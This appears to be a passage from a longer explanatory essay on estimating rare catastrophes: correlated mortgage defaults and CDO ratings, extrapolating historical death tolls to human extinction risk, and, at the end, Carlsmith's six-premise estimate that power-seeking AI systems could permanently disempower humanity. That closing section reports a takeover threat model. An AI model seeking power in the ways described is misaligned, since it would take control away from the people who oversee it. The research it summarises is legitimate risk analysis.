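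Banks made the securities by pooling many loans and selling claims on the payments, called *tranches* or slices. The junior slice takes the first losses, and the senior slice loses nothing until losses have used up every slice below it. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default and pay nothing if they do. The junior slice fails if either bond defaults, while the senior slice fails only if both do, which happens 1% of the time if the bonds are independent. If they always default together, the senior slice fails 10% of the time, as often as a single bond.

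The rating of a senior slice is therefore a claim that several things are very unlikely to go wrong together. According to *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, by the chief executive of the rating agency Moody's, a top-rated bond backed by a typical 2006 pool would lose money only if more than half the mortgages defaulted and the homes sold for just half their appraised value.

Lower slices had much less protection. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) examined securities made from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. BBB slices, rated near the bottom of the range considered suitable for cautious investors, were worthless once losses reached about 8% of the pool. In early 2007, forecasters expected losses of 3 to 5%.

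BBB slices were hard to sell, so bankers pooled them and sliced the new pool again. This new pool was called a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO), and most of its slices received the top rating, AAA. The argument was that if one BBB slice failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis. Between 1999 and 2007, banks issued 727 CDOs of this general kind, worth $641 billion.

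### The one-factor model

Agencies rated CDOs with versions of a model in which every borrower has a score and defaults if it falls below a threshold, much as people develop a condition in the liability-threshold model. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, writes the score as a mixture of two things:

score = √ρ × *Y* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*

*Y* is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ. If 5% of loans default on average, the threshold is −1.645.

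In a large pool, the borrowers' own luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on the shared factor. With an average default rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.2, about 3.3% of loans default when the factor is at its average. The share falls to 1% when the factor is one standard deviation above average and rises to 9% when it is one below. It exceeds 20% only when the factor is at least about two standard deviations below average.

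In general, if *p* is the average default rate,

P(share of defaults > *x*) = Φ{[Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*x*)] / √ρ}

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a bell-curve variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For *x* = 20%, the expression in curly brackets is (−1.645 + 0.753)/0.447, or −1.99, which gives a probability of 2.3%.

| Outcome | 100 independent loans | Large pool, correlation 0.2 |
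|---|---|---|
| Average share of defaults | 5% | 5% |
| Median share of defaults | 5% | 3.3% |
| Chance that under 1% default | 0.6% | 16% |
| Chance that over 5% default | 38% | 35% |
| Chance that over 10% default | 1.1% | 13% |
| Chance that over 20% default | 2 in 100 million | 2.3% |
| Chance that over 30% default | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.4% |

The difference in pool size hardly affects the comparison. Vasicek's correction treats 100 equal loans as a large pool with a correlation of 0.208 instead of 0.2.

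Correlation makes both very good and very bad outcomes more common. In about two thirds of cases, fewer than 5% of the correlated loans default, so investors would usually see fewer defaults than average. If ρ is above 0.5, the distribution becomes U-shaped, with peaks near zero and near total loss. At 0.2, moderate losses are still common because the shared factor only makes each default more likely, whereas a shared failure in the beta-factor model disables every pump at once.

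### How CDOs multiplied the error

Suppose a CDO contains 100 slices from 100 large pools, and each slice becomes worthless if more than 20% of the loans in its pool default. The CDO's own top slice loses money only if more than 12 of the 100 slices fail. Each slice has a 2.3% chance of failing. If each pool has its own independent factor, the top slice has a 1 in 1.8 million chance of losing money. But if all the pools share one factor, all 100 slices fail together, and the chance is 2.3%. An analyst could measure the correlation within every pool correctly and still be wrong about the top slice's chance of losing money by a factor of about 40,000.

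Real pools were probably closer to the second case. The rating agencies had rewarded banks for spreading each pool across the country, so the pools were very similar, and they contained loans from the same few years. Moody's still treated slices from different issuers as partly diversified. Cordell and colleagues point out that this would have made sense if one bank's loans had come mostly from the north-east and another's from California. Many CDOs also shared the same bonds, partly through contracts that copied a bond's gains and losses without anyone having to own it. In this way $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.

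Coval and colleagues simulated the effect of smaller errors. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would lose half its value if it did. The middle slice of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and the senior slice absorbed losses above 12%. They then pooled the 40 middle slices and divided the new pool at the same levels. The table gives the ratings that two of the slices would deserve, without plus or minus signs.

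| Assumptions | Senior slice of a first-round pool | Middle slice of the second-round pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default rate, correlation 0.2 | AAA | AAA |
| Default rate of 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| Default rate of 10% | A | Too low to rate |
| Correlation of 0.4 | A | B |
| Correlation of 0.6 | BBB | C |

(Their correlation of 0.2 isn't comparable with the one in the earlier example. Their results match a ρ of about 0.04 in the one-factor model.)

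Doubling the default rate to 10% reduced the expected payment on the first-round senior slice by only 0.01%, but it halved the expected payment on the second-round middle slice. These simulations also assumed that bonds in different pools defaulted independently. With a factor common to all the pools, the second-round slices would have looked even riskier.

### Predicted and actual losses

The rating agency Fitch estimated from historical data that a AAA corporate bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. Investors could reasonably expect a similar risk from a AAA slice of a CDO, since the agencies used the same scale for both. In 2007 alone, however, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt. Of 30 AAA slices of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to "junk", meaning below BBB.

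The CDOs suffered large losses as well as downgrades. Cordell and colleagues estimated write-downs of $420 billion on the $641 billion of CDOs, or 65%. About 71% of the write-downs had already happened, and the rest were forecasts. The slices below AAA made up roughly a quarter of a typical CDO built from BBB bonds, and a smaller share of safer kinds of CDO. Even if those slices lost everything, the AAA slices must have lost about half their value or more.

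AAA slices cut directly from mortgage pools did much better. The agencies eventually downgraded most of the subprime slices from 2006 and 2007 to junk, but by the end of 2013 losses on AAA mortgage securities issued without government backing averaged only about 2%. This fits the simulations, in which the first round of slicing is fairly robust and the second is very fragile.

### Correlation, bad loans or bad incentives

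The agencies underestimated correlation. Late in the crisis, Moody's replaced the correlation it had assumed for CDOs with a value two to three times higher. But the agencies also assumed the wrong average default rate. The table uses the one-factor model to compare the effects of these two errors on the chance that more than 20% of loans default.

| Correlation | Average default rate of 5% | Average default rate of 10% |
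|---|---|---|
| 0 (100 loans) | 2 in 100 million | 0.08% |
| 0.2 (large pool) | 2.3% | 12% |
| 0.4 (large pool) | 5.8% | 16% |

Assuming that defaults are completely independent is by far the worst mistake here. Once an analyst allows for some correlation, doubling the average default rate does more damage than doubling the correlation. The rating agencies did allow for some correlation between borrowers, so errors about the average may have mattered as much as errors about correlation, at least for single pools, but the correlation between pools was crucial for CDOs.

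It is hard to tell the two errors apart from a single crisis. If 20% of the loans in a pool default, the average default rate may have been 5% and the shared factor very bad, or the average may have been close to 20% all along. Data from thousands of pools doesn't help much if the same fall in house prices affected them all. The ratings may also have been reasonable and investors unlucky, though Griffin and Tang consider this improbable, citing earlier research on how markets priced the risk of an economic catastrophe.

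Poor lending raised the average default rate and probably the correlation between defaults. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while lenders accepted smaller deposits and less proof of income. A borrower with little equity who loses a job can sell or refinance while prices are rising, but not after they fall. Repayment of these loans therefore depended more on house prices, which affected all the borrowers. Bankers also seem to have put some of the worst securities into CDOs. Securities in CDOs were later downgraded at least twice as severely as comparable ones with the same initial rating.

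Rating agencies had a financial reason to be generous, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could choose a different agency. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee heard that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenues rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the agency gave. A faulty model can't explain that difference, though the model may still have been poor.

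Incentives are also only a partial explanation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the supposedly safest slices and lost heavily on them. Banks that knew the ratings were false would have had good reason to sell them all. But individual bankers earned bonuses on the volume of deals, so some could profit from securities on which their employers lost heavily.

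Froeba (2010), a former Moody's official, testified that most CDOs made from corporate loans stayed highly stable through the crisis. Their borrowers were companies in many industries, not households that all depended on house prices, and the loans had usually been sliced only once. The comparison suggests that the main problem was the combination of bad mortgages, a strong shared dependence on house prices, and repeated slicing.

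### What the calm years concealed

An investor who owned only senior slices would have had almost no warning. In the earlier example, a slice that is safe until 20% of loans default loses nothing 97.7% of the time. Defaults fall between 10% and 20% nearly five times as often as they exceed 20%, but the junior slices absorb all of those moderate losses, so for senior investors they are only near misses. Yet according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, all the bankers' sales documents its staff examined presented the stability of past ratings as a strength.

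The default record of the loans themselves was more informative, but it came from unusually good years. Moody's estimated correlation using data from a period when house prices were rising and few borrowers were behind on payments. It concluded that two mortgage securities were less correlated than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans.

The one-factor model shows how inaccurate estimates from such data can be. Suppose the true average default rate is 5% and the true correlation is 0.2, but all the data come from periods when the shared factor was above average. The observed default rate then averages only 1.6% and never exceeds 3.3%. An analyst who fits the model to these data will estimate a correlation of about 0.05 and put the chance of more than 20% of loans defaulting at around one in a billion, when the true chance is 2.3%. The average and the correlation are both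 underestimated because the data include no bad periods, and more loans from the same periods would not fix this. Because rises in house prices tend to last for years, a long run of good data is weak evidence that bad periods are rare.

Intermediate events before 2008 had provided some warning. Regional housing slumps, such as those in Texas in the 1980s and Southern California in the 1990s, had shown that defaults cluster when local prices fall, though not that prices could fall across the whole country at once. Early CDOs also got into trouble when they held a mixture of assets, including loans on mobile homes, aircraft leases and fees from mutual funds. Many people in the industry blamed the mixture, since no manager could be an expert in all of those markets, and made CDOs less diversified by switching to mortgages, which had performed well.

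Asking what would happen if house prices rose more slowly or fell was a better way to find the risk than waiting for defaults. In 2005, analysts at the bank Lehman Brothers found that new BBB subprime bonds were at risk of a downgrade if growth in house prices merely slowed to 5%. In March 2007, an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch what would happen to its ratings if prices fell by 1 to 2% for an extended period. Fitch replied that its models would break down completely, and that a 2% decline might harm bonds rated as high as AA or AAA. Neither answer required any record of joint defaults. Fitch's answer came too late for most investors, because banks had already issued most of the CDOs.

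Gary Witt, a manager at Moody's, proposed checking whether the agency's assumptions about CDOs were consistent with its assumptions about the mortgage bonds inside them. His superiors approved the project, but a contractual disagreement kept the agency from buying the necessary software.

### How regulators and modellers treat dependence now

Bank regulators still use the one-factor model. The international Basel rules, which adopted the formula in 2004, let approved banks estimate their own default rates but fix the correlation, ρ, at 0.15 for home loans. Banks must have enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. If 1% of a bank's home loans default in an average year, the formula gives a default rate of 11% for that worst year. If the correlation were zero, the formula would give 1% for that year too, and would require no capital for unexpected losses.

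A fixed correlation is harder to manipulate than a bank's own estimate, but it can still be wrong, and one national factor can't represent every link between borrowers. Vasicek found that the formula closely matched a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans with fourteen shared factors. This suggests that the simplification is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the simulation's correlations were correct.

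Regulators are much stricter about repeated slicing than about a single round. The Basel rules set a far higher minimum capital requirement for slices of slices than for the safest first-round slices, and the European Union has banned most new securities made from other slices since 2019. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed lower capital requirements for some first-round securities.

Coval and colleagues recommend treating the correlation and the default rate as uncertain instead of using a single best estimate for each. Suppose an analyst sees a 90% chance that 100 loans with a 5% default rate are independent and a 10% chance that their correlation is 0.2. The chance that more than 20 of them default is then about 0.23%, over 100,000 times higher than if the analyst were certain of independence. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the loans are correlated.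 Coval and colleagues accept that banks could issue far fewer AAA securities with this method.

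## Wars, famines and pandemics: from past death tolls to human extinction

Because human extinction has no precedent, several analysts have estimated its probability by extrapolating from historians' rough death tolls for centuries of wars, famines and epidemics to an event that kills everyone. Their estimates range from about nine in a trillion to about one in 1,000 per year.

### The deadliest events on record

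In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 episodes of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade. Eleven of those have happened since 1500, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year.

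Among the events that killed at least 1% within a decade, the chance of exceeding a given size was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of humanity killed. That is a power law with exponent 1. Steinhardt's figures imply

events per year that kill at least a share *r* ≈ 0.0002/*r*

| Share of humanity killed | Frequency under the rule | Frequency in the data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | Once in 5 years | Once in 12 years |
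| At least 1% | Once in 50 years | Once in about 50 years |
| At least 10% | Once in 500 years | Too few events to check |

The rule implies only about one event since 1500 that killed 10% of humanity, so the estimate of 0.2% a year comes mainly from the fitted line rather than from a count. The estimate for events that killed 1% is more reliable, but it still depends on 11 events. If those events were independent, the true rate could be from about 1% to 4% a year.

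At the 0.1% level, the data contain fewer than half as many events as the rule predicts. Steinhardt suggests that the true distribution may be lognormal, or that people recorded smaller events less often. The second explanation is plausible because a famine that killed 0.1% of humanity in 1500, about half a million people, might not appear on any list today if it happened in a region with few written records.

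The dates also suggest that some records are missing. The number of known catastrophes of every kind rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The true rate before 1900 was therefore probably higher than the recorded one. But the world has been unusually calm since the 1950s. Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. Better food supplies may explain the fall in famines, and that improvement may last. Steinhardt is less confident that peace between the great powers will last.

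Some of the death tolls are also disputed. Steinhardt mentions a 97% fall in the human population around the time of the prehistoric Toba eruption. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports in a research review, *Extinction of the human species*, that newer evidence makes such a near-extinction unlikely.

### How the causes combined

Many of these events had several causes. According to the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate in Asia drove rodents towards populated areas, which spread the disease. In Europe, a colder climate had already caused famines, which left people weaker when the plague arrived. Disease and famine both contributed to the fall of China's Ming dynasty, which the Qing replaced, and cold weather may have caused the famine. Famine also led to the unrest that began the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and many of its victims died of hunger and disease.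 Steinhardt's dataset includes the rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine.

These causes were not independent, because cold weather caused both hunger and disease, and war, famine and epidemics can each lead to the others. They were not all necessary, either. Plague kills well-fed people too, so famine probably multiplied the deaths from the Black Death without being necessary for it.

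A famine kills people even without a plague, as does a war without a famine, whereas a reactor's backup pump can fail without harming anyone. Because wars, famines and plagues each do harm on their own, one would expect many moderate disasters for each enormous one, and the historical record fits that expectation.

Steinhardt's evidence for multiple causes is a set of examples, though, not a systematic count. Europe's cold period lasted for centuries, and nothing like the Black Death followed most of its famines. Nobody has compared the catastrophes with all the times the same conditions occurred and far fewer people died.

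Steinhardt also looked at other species, whose extinctions are on record. About 34% of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the usual rate. The review that Steinhardt follows attributes most of the losses in Australia and on islands to humans, most of those in Eurasia to climate, and those in North America mainly to humans, with climate contributing. Extinctions can therefore have one dominant cause in some places and a combination of causes in others.

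### Extending the curve to everyone

If the 1/*r* rule held up to 100%, an event that killed everyone would happen about once in 5,000 years, a 2% chance per century. Steinhardt stops at 10%, and there are good reasons to distrust extending the rule from there to 100%.

Extrapolating from past death tolls may overstate the risk of extinction because the last survivors are the hardest to kill. Some people live in remote places, and others spend months in submarines or have years of stored food. An epidemic also slows as it runs out of people to infect. Steinhardt notes that pathogens and predators rarely exterminate a species for this reason, unless they can also live on another species.

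Human survival so far supports the same conclusion. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 5,000 per year, our species would have had about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of surviving the roughly 300,000 years it has existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 per year. That limit is 174 times lower than the 1 in 5,000 that the 1/*r* rule gives.

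But the record is a limited guide to the present. Early humans lived in scattered bands that could not fight a world war or spread an epidemic by air travel. The researcher Seth Baum cautions that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because if humans had died out, nobody would be around to study it.

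The extension may instead understate the risk because almost all the data come from before nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. One team of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through crop failures after smoke blocked the sun, though another team expects much less smoke. If the first team is right, such a war could kill over half of humanity, a far larger share than any war on Steinhardt's list did.

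### Why the largest events could cause most of the harm

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who worry about wars at all should worry most about the largest ones. As with reactor losses, the argument depends on whether the exponent is above or below 1. If the exponent is *a*, events in each tenfold range of sizes cause 10¹⁻ᵃ times as many expected deaths as events in the range below. The table shows the exponents Hanson collected for deaths.

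| Disaster | Exponent | Expected deaths from each tenfold range, compared with the range below |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.4 times |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 2.6 times |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 3.9 times |
| Measles and whooping cough | 0.26 | 5.5 times |

Most of the expected deaths from war come from the very largest wars, including wars bigger than any so far, whereas small terrorist attacks together matter more than large ones. Hanson thinks social collapse may be part of the reason. A modern city needs electricity, water, food and transport, and if any one of them fails for long, the rest can fail too, so deaths grow faster than the initial damage.

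The conclusion is valid only if the power law holds for disasters larger than any on record. Hanson acknowledges this and treats the power law as a reference case. For earthquakes, the assumption is hard to defend, because no plausible earthquake could directly kill people on every continent.

To get from large wars to extinction, Hanson had to decide what happens near 100%. One version has a hard cutoff, in which deaths increase with the severity of the disaster until everyone is dead. The chance of extinction is then about 1 in 1,000 per year. The other version has a soft cutoff, because people differ in how well they can resist. If *S* is the severity and *T* is the world population, the number of deaths *D* is given by

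1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

When *S* is small, deaths are about equal to *S*. When *S* equals the whole population, half of humanity dies, and when it is nine times the population, 90% dies. Beyond that, a disaster has to be about ten times as severe to leave a tenth as many survivors, and with an exponent of 0.41, such a disaster is 2.6 times rarer. Hanson assumed that humanity needs at least 100 survivors living near one another to avoid extinction. The chance of fewer surviving is about 1 in 500,000 per year.

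The two versions give very similar estimates for wars that kill 1% of humanity, but their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 500. Historical data can't show which version is closer to the truth, because the difference depends on how much people vary in their ability to survive something that has never happened.

The choice of cutoff also affects which precautions help. With a soft cutoff, refuges that halved the number of survivors humanity needs would cut the extinction risk by about 25%. With a hard cutoff, such refuges are nearly useless because almost no disaster leaves a population close to the minimum, so it is better to prevent large disasters altogether.

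### Estimates from war deaths

Vasco Grilo (2024) reached a very different answer in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. The worst years in that period did cause most of the deaths, as Hanson would expect. About three quarters came from the 22% of years in which conflict killed more than 0.1% of humanity.

Grilo first fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median estimate of the annual chance of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5%. At 5% a year, humanity's chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 would have been about 4 in 100 trillion, so at least some of those fits must be badly wrong.

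Grilo put more weight on power laws fitted to successively smaller groups of the worst years.

| Years used for the fit | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Worst 48% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Those with deaths above about 0.1% of humanity | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst 32 years | About 9 in a trillion |

The first row is close to Stephen Clare's earlier estimate of a 0.95% chance of extinction from war between 2023 and 2099. The last row is about 14 million times lower. Grilo prefers the last row because the most extreme years should best predict even more extreme ones, and considers 32 data points enough.

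That preference is reasonable in principle, but these 32 points probably contain much less information than 32 separate wars would. After Grilo's adjustments, the highest death rates are in the first half of the seventeenth century, because of the Thirty Years' War. The worst 30 years in the dataset all have death rates between about 0.6% and 1%. Many of those values may therefore come from the same war, counted once for each year it lasted. A group of similar values with nothing above them makes a fitted curve fall very steeply.

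The adjustments are also uncertain. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, estimated that they include only 3 to 5% of the actual deaths in 1400 and around 10% in the 1700s, but called these figures little better than a wild guess. Grilo scaled up the early deaths accordingly. Without this adjustment, the worst years would be those of the two world wars.

Annual data also make extinction look harder than it is, because a war and the famine after it could kill everyone over five years without killing everyone in any single year. Grilo expects critics to object that weapons have become more destructive, and replies that this was also true between 1400 and 2000. However, only two nuclear weapons were used in war during that period, both in the Second World War.

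Two teams fitted simple power laws to the same list of 118 wars between 1816 and 1980 and got exponents of about 0.4 and 0.8, possibly because they started their fits at different war sizes. With the lower exponent, a war 1,000 times as large is about 16 times rarer, and with the higher one it is about 250 times rarer. Both exponents are below 1, so Hanson's point about expected deaths still holds, but an extinction estimate based on them would not be very reliable.

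Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, surveyed methods for estimating the likelihood of human extinction and other global catastrophes. They rated extrapolation from past data low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, but high for ease of use. In one example, two analyses used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues think such figures may still serve as a starting point to revise with better evidence.

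### Three layers of defence

Another approach is to divide extinction into steps and estimate each one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a catastrophe starts, how it reaches a global scale and how it reaches everyone. Each step has its own layer of defence, which they call prevention, response and resilience. The chance that a particular risk causes extinction is

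*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery.

Suppose that for some risk over the next century, *c* is 10%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 1%, so the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. Halving any of the three halves the total, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending money on the layer whose probability is easiest to halve. A large asteroid impact is global almost at once, so the response layer would not be the easiest in that case. With a big enough budget, it usually makes sense to strengthen all three layers, because each becomes harder to improve as the cheap measures run out.

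The formula holds only if *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures, because the layers may fail together, like the hospital's checks. For example, the great powers might be hostile to each other in one century out of ten, which would weaken all three layers at once.

| | Ordinary century (90%) | Hostile century (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Response fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
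| Resilience fails | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1% |
| All three fail | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 363 |

Each layer fails as often on average as before, but extinction is now about 28 times as likely, because a catastrophe is a sign of a hostile century. Once a catastrophe has begun, the chance that the response fails is 32.5%, not 10%, and once it is global, the chance that resilience fails is 8.5%, not 1%.

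The link also leaves fewer warnings, with about 11 global catastrophes with survivors for every extinction, compared with 99 if the layers were independent.

Nearly all of the risk in this example comes from the hostile centuries, so making them half as common would roughly halve it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions *risk factors* and think that reducing them may be better than working on any one threat. They did not model interactions between the layers, which could raise or lower the risk. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for instance, might slow research on a treatment but also make it harder for terrorists to operate.

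### One catastrophe after another

A global catastrophe can itself be a risk factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that two in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. Suppose that catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity happen once in 500 years, as the 1/*r* rule suggests, and that each leaves the world weakened for a decade. If the catastrophes are independent, a second one strikes during that decade about once in 25,000 years. If the first makes the second ten times as likely while the world is weak, such a pair occurs about once in 2,800 years, though most pairs would still leave survivors.

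ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that combined causes are a common theme in the research, because most known threats could cause a global catastrophe but would probably not kill everyone on their own. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, but thinks one could contribute. Similarly, a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid.

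Mass extinctions provide the best physical evidence of disasters with several combined causes. At the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, warming, more acidic oceans and a loss of oxygen in the water each added to the stress on species. An asteroid hit Earth 66 million years ago, when huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged the environment. But some of these stresses built up over thousands of years, and the species involved, unlike humans, could not store food or plan ahead.

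For humans, research on combined causes consists mostly of classifications, scenarios and proposals for further work. Nobody has a reliable probability for any combination, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats at once. Beard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which represent how each event changes the probability of others and so handle shared causes better than simple fault trees. Someone still has to supply those probabilities, and when data are scarce, the result can depend heavily on the initial guesses.

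### Do extinction risks have smaller versions?

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse without recovery. Ord estimated the risk at about 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and for human-made risks that nobody has foreseen. In a 2020 online discussion, one participant objected that these figures were too high. The participant argued that if such risks had a 3% chance of killing everyone, smaller versions that killed 10% of people should be much more common, and nobody had seen any.

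One reply was that engineered pandemics will become possible on a large scale only when the technology is widespread. Their absence so far is therefore weak evidence about the future.

Another participant denied that a disaster that kills 10% of people must be more likely than one that kills everyone. Only a narrow range of asteroid sizes would kill about 10%, whereas every asteroid above a certain size would kill everyone. A physics experiment that accidentally destroyed the planet would have no smaller version. An agent able and willing to kill 10% of humanity might also be able and willing to kill the rest, which this participant thought was true of AI.

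The same participant argued that the critic's reasoning proved too much. If events that kill 10% of people must be far more common than extinctions, then events that kill 1% must be more common still, and so on down. Since unknown risks were not regularly killing even 0.1% of people, their chance of causing extinction would have to be almost zero. People could have reasoned the same way in 1917 or 1944, just before the 1918 influenza pandemic and the first use of nuclear weapons, and would have been wrong.

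The critic replied that several pandemics had killed a large share of the people they reached, but none had killed everyone, and that small wars had always greatly outnumbered large ones. New dangers had also killed many people without threatening extinction. Cars, for instance, killed about 60 million people in the twentieth century, which nobody in 1900 could have foreseen.

A third participant thought both historical examples supported the critic. There had been many lesser pandemics before 1918. The first nuclear weapons could not have killed everyone, and two bombings, many tests and the Cuban Missile Crisis gave warning as arsenals grew. The participant who had chosen the examples conceded that they were poor and came to agree that most risks have smaller versions. By the end, both participants thought the critic's main mistake was to expect smaller versions of technologies that barely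 existed yet.

They also discussed a selection effect. People soon discover a risk that has frequent smaller versions, so the risks that remain unknown are more likely to be the kind that gives no warning. The third participant accepted this but added that the absence of smaller versions should also make people think unknown risks are less likely overall.

The asteroid example is less clear than either side suggested. According to Ord's figures, an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide strikes in about one century in 6,000, and a larger one in about one century in 1.5 million. The smaller ones are 250 times as common, but most of them would kill far fewer than 10% of people. Suppose a 10-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone. If a 5-kilometre one would kill 10%, then about four asteroids between 5 and 10 kilometres wide strike for each larger one. If it takes an 8-kilometre asteroid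 to kill 10%, the ratio of asteroids between 8 and 10 kilometres to larger ones is less than one to one.

Hanson's two cutoffs represent the same disagreement. With the hard cutoff and an exponent of 0.41, there are fewer than two wars that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity for each one that kills everyone. With the soft cutoff, there are thousands. Whether smaller versions of an extinction-level disaster are common therefore depends largely on how much people differ in their exposure. A pathogen that spreads from person to person will usually leave some survivors because people's circumstances vary so much, but those differences wouldn't protect anyone from an event that destroys the planet.

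### How much the absence of smaller disasters matters

The strength of this evidence depends on how common smaller versions should be and how long people have been exposed to the risk. The table shows how likely it is that no smaller version would have happened by now if the risk had a constant 3% chance per century of killing everyone.

| Smaller versions expected for each extinction | No smaller version in 20 years | No smaller version in 100 years |
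|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 94% | 74% |
| 100 | 55% | 5% |

Twenty quiet years are weak evidence except in the bottom row, and even in that row, twenty quiet years are more likely than not. They are even weaker evidence for a new technology, because the danger was probably lower in the early years than it will be later. A century without smaller versions is strong evidence only if we would expect smaller versions to be about 100 times as common as extinctions.

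Nobody knows how common smaller versions of an extinction-level disaster should be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the extinction risk is zero, a 25% chance that it is 3% per century with 100 smaller versions for each extinction, and a 25% chance that it is 3% per century with only one. The initial estimate is 1.5% per century. After 100 years without a smaller version, it falls by a third, to about 1.0%. The possibility that smaller versions are rare now accounts for 95% of the estimate, so an extinction, if it happened, would be more likely to come without warning.

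The absence of intermediate events should therefore substantially reduce estimates of long-standing risks that normally come in all sizes, such as natural pandemics. It should reduce estimates only slightly for engineered pandemics, and hardly at all for a physics accident that would either do nothing or destroy everything. Estimating the risk of such an accident requires physics. Cosmic rays have caused collisions more energetic than those in particle accelerators for billions of years, which is some evidence that accelerator experiments are safe.

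Near misses can help estimate the risk of a large disaster when there are no smaller ones to count. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a size that has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. There is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, so astronomers could estimate the risk much better by counting those that pass close by. For engineered pandemics, a comparable record would include laboratory escapes and failed attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill almost everyone outside the cult, tried to make a weapon from anthrax in the 1990s. It had the motive but not the ability, so the attempt would not appear in a list of large death tolls.

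## AI catastrophe: multiplied steps and the dispute over warning shots

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't extrapolate from past ones as Hanson and Grilo did with wars. Instead, they have divided an imagined AI catastrophe into steps and multiplied the probabilities of those steps. They disagree about how to choose the steps, and about whether smaller AI disasters would come first and give people time to react.

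### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The paper covers systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Its argument has six premises, each given a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

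| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
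| The power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Multiplying low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but left the figures for each premise unchanged.

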